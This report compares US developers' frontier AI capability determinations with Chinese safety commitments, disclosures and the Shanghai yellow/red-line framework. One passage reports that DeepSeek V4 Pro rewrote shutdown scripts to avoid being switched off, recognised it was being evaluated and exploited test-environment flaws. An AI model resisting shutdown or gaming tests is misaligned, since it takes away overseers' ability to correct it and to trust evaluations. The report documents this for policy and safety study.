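# Chinese frontier AI risk frameworks, and whether US companies' capability determinations can serve as shared reference points

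## Capability thresholds and the first determinations by US companies

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, how much dangerous capability it will tolerate, and what it will do when a model exceeds that limit. Most of the companies that have published one are American. Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have announced that particular models had reached a danger threshold in their frameworks, or had come so close that the company could no longer rule it out. Chinese developers have made promises about the same risks, and in 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based Concordia AI published their own framework. Negotiators from the two countries would need a common way to refer to dangerous models, and the American announcements are an obvious candidate. Their usefulness for this depends on what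 the companies tested, who decided, and how firm the findings are.

### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three. The first safety frameworks for such models date from 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks, lists twelve companies that have published one, none of them Chinese. The dangers these twelve frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research.

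Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen a model's safeguards or stop. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold is reached when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Regulators in older industries routinely use such limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that no model may raise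 the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

A model can have a dangerous ability without posing a high risk. It may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, while the expected harm stays low because filters block the answers or novices cannot get the materials. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, but they find current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to first set an acceptable level of risk, then work out which abilities would push risk above it, and decide mainly by those abilities.

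Companies have largely skipped the first step, which is to define how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and no company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds are also imprecise. Many depend on "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with what that person could do without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) objects that terms like "meaningful uplift" are not quantified, and that capability tests cannot measure how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

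A determination is a developer's or tester's declared finding that a named model has, has not or may have reached a threshold. "May have" is necessary because a failed test of dangerous ability is much less conclusive than a successful one. Better prompting, more tools or further training might have brought the ability out (testers call this effort elicitation). Developers therefore look for tests that a model fails so clearly that they can rule the danger out. Once the model stops failing them, the developer can keep testing or make a precautionary determination, which means acting as though the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with precautionary determinations. Google also took precautions but left open whether the threshold had been reached.

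### The findings of 2025

Anthropic made the first determination in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, every model ships under an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections against misuse and theft. Earlier models had all shipped under ASL-2, but a model that reaches the CBRN-3 threshold needs ASL-3. To test whether Opus 4 had reached it, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points, which is an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed an uplift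 of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk.

The result fell on the safe side of Anthropic's own line, but the company still judged it too close to rule out the danger. The arithmetic supports that caution, because the ratio could lie anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6 if both averages move to the edges of their margins. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score in the other group would have meant an uplift of only 4, so the trial could either clear Opus 4 or fail to clear it, but could never have put a model above the upper line.

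Results from other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the ASL-3 level. The model did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. It could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic concedes that it does not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Ho and Berg (2025) discussed the same doubt in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a few weeks after the model's release.

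Anthropic made the decision internally, though it consulted outside experts on the results. One team wrote up the evidence, a second criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the determination. They concluded only that they could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, and Anthropic described the stronger protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, they found that ASL-2 was enough.

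Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that followed. Separate AI models check what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower checks run afterwards, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the filters. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it without safeguards. These controls include a two-person rule for access and a limit on outbound data traffic, which prevents anyone from quickly copying out such a large file. The company designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

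OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product rated "high" for biological risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in this field if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

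The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any previous OpenAI model but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The clearest gain was on ten very hard questions chosen by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. These questions depend on searching the scientific literature, and the agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced user back by months.

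OpenAI's previous models were already on the cusp of High, and the company's deciding argument was that a series of individually minor steps could carry a model over the threshold. It also warned that its scores were a lower bound on what the agent could do. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such cases under the framework, recommended the High rating, and OpenAI adopted it. The company trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and applied a two-stage filter to all of its traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer is dangerous. On deliberately hard examples, the second stage caught about 84% of the answers it should have flagged. OpenAI also bans offending accounts and may notify the police in extreme cases.

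Google DeepMind went less far. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and a lower "alert threshold" for each. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. On 1 August 2025 the company announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model for hard reasoning problems, had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had used multiple-choice questions, open questions graded by specialists, and long adversarial sessions with experts. They found the model's answers more detailed than those of earlier models and potentially usable in some areas, though gaps remained. The company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states only "More evaluation needed" on whether the model had reached the critical level.

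Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision. Google called its approach precautionary and added filters on the model's answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans, and had its own testers try to break these defences. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had triggered a similar alert for cyberattack. Deep Think triggered it again but stayed below the critical level. In tests of autonomous attack, it solved all 13 medium-difficulty challenges and 3 of the 13 hard ones.

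Three companies reached similar conclusions about biology within three months, but their findings are only partly independent. All three used virology questions from SecureBio and drew on the same public set of laboratory questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Using the same questions makes the results easier to compare, but a flaw in them would mislead all three companies.

### Determinations and revisions in 2026

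Cyber capability produced a firmer finding in 2026. OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest cyber level, if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. In a first notice about Astra, then unreleased, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule this level out. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower, at High. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold. This positive determination came some fourteen months after ChatGPT agent had fallen short even of High in the same field. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, with safeguards that Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists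 as stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and closer monitoring. Google has so far reported only that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces.

The companies have also rewritten their thresholds. When Google assessed Deep Think, its critical level for these weapons was a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The September 2025 version, as quoted by METR, refers to uplift for actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google made this change within two months of leaving open whether the model had reached the earlier threshold, and the new wording comes closer to a risk threshold. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the revision sharpened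 the definitions. An April 2026 update added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for less extreme risks. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, by contrast, puts less weight on whether a model crosses each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Some revisions may be improvements, but Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anyone who cites a determination therefore has to cite the version of the framework it was based on.

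### Four uses of a determination

A rival can at least treat such a finding as evidence about a model. A Chinese laboratory can read that people with Opus 4 scored 63% on a weapons plan and people without it scored 25%. It can doubt the method, repeat the trial or compare the figures with its own without conceding anything. But a precautionary determination is weak evidence, because it reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model. The finding on Astra is stronger in this respect.

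Others can also borrow the wording of a threshold without accepting any company's view of which models have reached it. US companies already do something like this among themselves. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes an emerging consensus among member firms on the main cyber thresholds. A government that adopted such wording would accept that the threshold is sensible but still decide for itself what its own models can do.

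More is at stake when a determination becomes a precedent for what developers must do. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and switched on the safeguards that go with the rating. It then did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model. A state that accepted this precedent would be agreeing that its own developers must apply comparable safeguards once their models come equally close to the threshold, even if nobody has proved the danger.

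The last use is as a binding verdict, which settles the matter and creates obligations. The nearest existing example is a domestic law, California's SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that declares a threshold reached may therefore be fined if it doesn't apply the safeguards it promised, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Between states, a binding verdict would mean that the Chinese government accepted an American company's judgment as final, perhaps even about a Chinese model.

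US companies have a reason to want others to adopt their thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that certain protections will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. But Chinese officials cannot see all the evidence they would have to rely on. Anthropic withholds some of its weapons-related thresholds and results, and publishes nothing from the nuclear tests it runs with the US Department of Energy. Google DeepMind keeps its detailed threat models private. Both have sound reasons, since full disclosure could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Each company also chose its own tests, set its own thresholds and made the final decision itself, so it is unclear whether a rival state could use findings it had no part in producing.

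## What Chinese developers have promised and published

Chinese developers have made public promises about severe AI risks since 2024, and in the autumn of 2026 several also published test results or announced new precautions. The promises state only what the developers intend to do. Making a capability determination means comparing a test result, such as one model's score on a set of virology questions, with a threshold for how much dangerous ability is too much. A framework sets those thresholds, and a company without them can test every model it releases and still never make a determination.

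Negotiators could look for overlap between American and Chinese companies' capability determinations if both existed. If Chinese companies have only promises and test scores, Chinese negotiators would have to work from a rival's findings or start from scratch.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise closest to the American frameworks is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them that day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The only Chinese one was Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese startups, joined after the summit. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports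 that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but does not take their absence as proof that they lacked interest.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to check whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it has come. It also agrees to explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no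 safeguard can achieve that, it agrees not to develop or deploy the model. The signatories promised to show how they had done all this in a framework published before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Every signatory thus promised to have thresholds, but the commitments don't set any. Each company may define its own by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where the model will be used. It has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Two companies could meet these conditions with thresholds that can't be compared, for example if one limits what a model can help a novice do and the other limits the expected harm after safeguards. In a statement that the UK government published with the commitments, Zeng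 Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for thresholds to be "interoperable" across companies and countries.

The commitments also say that companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, so Zhipu would consult Beijing and OpenAI would consult Washington. Companies should also share details they cannot publish with their home government or a body it appoints. Nothing in the commitments obliges Zhipu to acknowledge OpenAI's thresholds or findings. But the signatories agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments have joined. If China and the United States ever agreed on a common threshold, the companies that signed in Seoul would already have promised to align their own with it.

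Signatories may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. A company could therefore decide that a model had reached a threshold, tell only its government, and still comply. So a Chinese signatory that has published no determination may still have made one, but other governments cannot refer to a finding they have never seen.

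### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the same ministry, announced it. By Singer's count, all but Zhipu were making such promises for the first time.

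Singer found passages in the Chinese document so similar to the Seoul text, and sometimes identical to it, that the Seoul text probably inspired the document directly. The table compares the Seoul text with Singer's account of the Chinese document. Both include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things to find its weaknesses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
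|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes, by company staff and outsiders | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Organisational structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Further research on risks | Yes | Yes |
| Use of frontier models on global challenges | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights, and safeguards against insiders | Fuller requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
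| Open-source releases | No clause | A specific line on appropriate safety measures |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes, set by each company | No counterpart in Singer's comparison |
| Steps to take once a model reaches a threshold | Yes, up to a halt in development or deployment | No counterpart in Singer's comparison |

According to Singer, the Chinese text differs most from the Seoul commitments on thresholds. Singer describes those commitments as "fundamentally focused" on red lines and on what companies would do if a model crossed one. Singer's tentative explanation is that the Chinese government wanted AI to stimulate growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, was anxious not to appear to be over-regulating AI, so red lines might have looked too restrictive.

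A company that signed only the Chinese commitments, as DeepSeek did, has therefore promised to look for severe threats but not to say in advance what it would do about them. It can fulfil that promise without ever being in a position to make a capability determination. The Chinese text does go further than the Seoul one in addressing open-source releases, which are the more pressing problem for companies that let anyone download their models.

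The Chinese promises may also have more influence in China than voluntary promises usually do. Singer points out that the same alliance drafted an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that Chinese regulators later based their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on it. If regulators used the 2024 commitments in the same way, those rules would call for testing and openness but not necessarily set a threshold.

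### Frameworks from the three Seoul signatories

METR's 2025 survey of published frameworks included no Chinese company, although the Paris deadline had passed. Going by the survey, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all failed to deliver the document they had promised. But the survey does not cover 2026, and a policy published only in Chinese, or inside a stock exchange filing, would be easier to miss than one on an English website.

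Zhipu has since given some sign of a working procedure. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on Chinese companies' recent safety work, reports that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in stages. That fits the Seoul promise to assess a model before deployment. With a published framework, outsiders would also have known what the reviewers were looking for, what finding would have stopped the next stage, and who would have decided.

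Less information is available about the other two, MiniMax and 01.AI. Thorbecke's column does not include them among the companies that had begun to take safety more seriously. It lists Zhipu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of which only Zhipu signed in Seoul. So far, a company's signature has been a poor predictor of whether it would publish anything.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, produced the Chinese framework that does set thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the framework's yellow lines as early warning indicators and its red lines as intolerable thresholds. Neither organisation can commit Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI to anything.

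### How many releases came with test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models to see how often Chinese developers publish safety results. Nine leading companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) had released the models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the figures from a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety material but no result that clearly belonged to that model.

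Thorbecke describes the 3.6% as models "accompanied by" a safety report, which is too generous, since in 22 of the 31 cases the result appeared after launch. Such a result can inform users and other researchers, but the public cannot tell whether it influenced the decision to release.

The count is unfair to the companies in some ways. It averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include small models and minor variants that even a strict framework might not require them to test fully. It also starts two years before any company had a frontier safety framework. A separate figure for each company's most capable models since 2024 would be more informative, as would the same count for American developers. On the other hand, the figures may make the companies look better than they should, because a safety result need not concern severe harm. A negotiator would learn nothing about biological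 weapons from a model's score for refusing to produce offensive text.

The count also cannot reveal private tests, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, but there is good evidence that they take place. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, describes evaluations that CAICT released in July 2025. They covered fifteen models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. CAICT classed one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. The other two were presumably in a higher class. ChinAI notes that most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous, so outsiders can learn that a state-backed tester had concerns about some Chinese models, but usually not which ones.

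Since SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, its figures leave out the most substantial Chinese disclosures, which came in the following weeks.

### Outside tests of Hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and said the weights and system cards would follow within days. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Tencent named cybersecurity and biological safety as particular concerns. The card ran to 81 pages, and Thorbecke says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, carried out these evaluations before the model's release, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

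The card would still have been late by SemiAnalysis's measure, since Tencent announced the model first. For an open-weight model, though, the date that matters is when the weights are released, because the company can add safeguards or cancel the release until then but cannot recall the model afterwards.

The Hy4 card clearly reports test results. It does more than that only if Tencent or its testers compared those results with a threshold. Neither Thorbecke nor Stan mentions one, but both wrote brief accounts of a long document, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none. Still, when Anthropic and OpenAI decided to treat a model as dangerous, they announced the decision themselves and made it the focus of their publicity. Tencent's announcement stressed its commitment to responsible open-source development.

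More is known about the assessment of DeepSeek's flagship model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia AI, which published it in late November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms make the assessment more independent than the US companies' determinations about their own models. However, DeepSeek chose and paid its assessor, and the assessment appeared about three months after the August version of the model it covers, too late to influence that release.

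The testers looked at five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran the model with and without additional guardrails (protective systems around the model). They compared it with the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of both the best proprietary and the best open-weight models.

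The model can help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and may make some laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge, such as working out why an experiment failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It has considerable knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest of the models in that field. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still lagged clearly behind the other models.

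In tests related to control, V4 Pro showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution with these figures because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated on this kind of test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the shutdown as part of a game and resist more readily. V4 Pro also showed some tendency to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

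The safeguards were weaker than the overall scores suggest. When attackers adapted their methods to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. But guardrails apply only when a service includes them, and V4 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without them. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already found the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, which makes their weakness the best supported of the findings.

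Concordia AI tested V4 Pro by sending requests through an interface and reading the answers, without inspecting or altering the model. This method suits testing a model offered as an online service, but a capable attacker with the weights could do more, such as train the model further on material it had refused to discuss. The scores are therefore best read as a minimum of what V4 Pro can be made to do.

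### A ranking is not a threshold

Concordia AI's main finding on dangerous capabilities is that V4 Pro ranks below the best models of its time. The published summary does not say whether the model crosses any threshold, which is surprising because Concordia AI helped write a framework with both yellow and red lines.

A comparison with other models cannot replace a threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability. If V4 Pro is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, it might be just above the High threshold or well below it. The ranking also changes as other companies' models improve, so a model could be close to the frontier in January and far behind it in June but no less useful to an attacker.

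The finding that V4 Pro cannot complete an autonomous attack on a live target is closer to a capability determination. It describes an ability in absolute terms and resembles part of OpenAI's definition of its Critical level for cyberattack. A negotiator could ask an American tester to check this claim, and open weights would make that easier.

The biological results are harder to classify. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology even though it had done worse than the median scientist on faulty laboratory protocols. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro exceeds human baselines on selected biological benchmarks, and thinks the model may help with tasks including laboratory troubleshooting. The tests and human comparison groups may differ, so this does not mean that V4 Pro would be High under OpenAI's framework. But that framework would have required DeepSeek to decide whether it could still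 rule out the danger given results like these. DeepSeek has no comparable public obligation, and it did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment on the assessment.

### Precautions without a declared threshold

Several Chinese companies took precautions in late 2026 that look like responses to a threshold. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4 (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Thorbecke also reports that Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

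These steps suit the way Chinese companies release their models. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google concluded that a model might be dangerous, they relied heavily on measures that work only while the company hosts the model, such as filters and account bans. Stan points out that most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and whoever downloads such a model can run it without the filters. A developer that wants to publish the weights has to make the model itself less dangerous, delay the release, or hold back the most capable version, and the Chinese companies did each of these.

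This makes American determinations harder to use as a precedent. If China accepted that a precautionary finding on biology must lead to the safeguards OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent, its open-weight developers would have to change how they release their models to comply. A precedent that required only comparably strong protection would allow other methods, but someone would have to show that a method such as limiting the training data protects as well as a filter does.

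Moonshot's step is similarly hard to judge. A model can lose some of its hacking ability and still be dangerous. Moonshot may have aimed for a level it considered safe, or it may have removed only what it could without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell which it did or whether the reduction went far enough.

Precautions show that a company took a danger seriously enough to give something up. Moonshot accepted a weaker model even though developers in its field like to advertise high scores. A Chinese negotiator could fairly argue that such measures matter more than declarations, and an American one could reply that a company can move a limit it has never stated whenever competition requires.

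### Who has declared that a model reached a threshold

The clearest Chinese announcement that models had crossed a threshold came from Concordia AI, an outside tester. It runs what it describes as China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. The platform tests models for misuse and loss of control, and its second version launched in July 2026. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as "multiple models cross key threshold". In May, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated.

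An announcement like this has the form of a determination but does not trigger new protections. Anthropic's policy linked its finding on Claude Opus 4 to stronger protections, which the company could put in place itself. Concordia AI can publish a warning, but the developer decides how to respond. CAICT is closer to government, and its risk classes may carry more authority in private. But most of its reported results are anonymous, so other countries can seldom connect them with a particular model.

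Thorbecke describes further evidence on loss of control from a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University. The laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of losing human control were already present and measurable. Thorbecke also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who said that keeping AI systems safe once they can improve themselves would require international cooperation. His statement is significant because Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although it commits the company to nothing specific.

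As Thorbecke and Stan describe the late 2026 disclosures, none of the five companies announced that its own model had reached a threshold or that it could no longer rule this out. The lack of such announcements should not reassure anyone about the models, because a company with no published threshold has nothing to announce, however capable its model may be.

Chinese testers already use American models as reference points. To show how dangerous V4 Pro was, Concordia AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. It didn't need to accept OpenAI's rating of that model or ask for OpenAI's private evidence.

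## How the Shanghai framework sets its yellow and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote together and released as version 1.0 in July 2025, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable dangers. The laboratory also tested 18 models, half of them American, and published which side of the lines it thought they fell on. Chinese researchers have therefore already made determinations about US models, the reverse of the case in which Beijing would have to rely on American findings.

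### A guideline with official goodwill

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the framework as a "guideline" for developers of general-purpose models. The framework covers every stage of risk management, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to mitigation and governance. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, announced it at the conference as part of SafeWork, a group of safety projects that also includes a training platform and a reasoning model. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. As a co-author, Concordia AI has an interest in making that claim, but the claim is consistent with METR's survey, which found no Chinese company with a framework.

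The framework is not binding on any company. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and its ideas have some official support, though this falls well short of a regulator adopting the thresholds. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's National Development and Reform Commission, singled out the principle behind the framework as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking.

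The principle is the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou first presented at the 2024 conference. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set it out that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*. On a graph of AI safety against capability, progress would follow a 45-degree line if both improved at the same rate. They think capability is far ahead of safety, and they call the result "crippled AI". They allow some deviation from the line, so the "law" is a recommendation about how AI should develop.

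Red lines lie in the corner of the graph where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues took them from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Participants had named five dangers: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattack and deception. Yang and colleagues intended the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a US company. A model above the yellow line would need more rigorous assurance than the basic testing required below it.

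Because the framework draws on Anthropic's policy, it is easier for people in China and the US to discuss. Its Chinese designers had read the policy and built on its idea of a threshold that triggers stronger protections, without accepting any finding Anthropic had made about a model. They also wanted scientists to agree on where the boundaries should lie, which a company cannot achieve through its own policy.

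### From a threat scenario to a zone

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* begins by identifying three things about each risk: the deployment environment (where the model would operate), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). In biology, for instance, the environment ranges from a novice's home to an organisation with hundreds of researchers and sophisticated laboratories. The threat source may be someone trying to make a known pathogen, and the capability may be working out why an experiment failed. For deception, the threat source is the model itself.

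Put together, the three answers describe how a harm could come about. The laboratory uses them to identify outcomes it considers unacceptable, which become red lines, and concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes, which become yellow lines. It then places each model in a zone:

- In the green zone, a developer may deploy the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model.
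- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

A yellow rating thus allows a release under tighter conditions, much as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections.

The whole procedure is easiest to follow for cyber offence. The laboratory distinguishes between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out the attack by itself. In the first scenario, the threat source is a criminal with some technical knowledge who wants to exploit known vulnerabilities more quickly. The environment is a computer with standard hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The enabling capability is security knowledge combined with general skill at coding, reasoning and using tools.

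The laboratory defined the red line as an outcome, in which a model gains the capacity to cause real-world destruction through cyberattack. The yellow line had to be measurable straight away, so testers used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges from hacking competitions in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted each challenge once, with a limit of 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

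The laboratory defines the safety score as 1 minus the share of challenges solved, and recommends a yellow line at 0.6. A model crosses it by solving more than 16 of the 40 challenges. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved the most, with ten. Its safety score of 0.75 put it in the green zone for this scenario.

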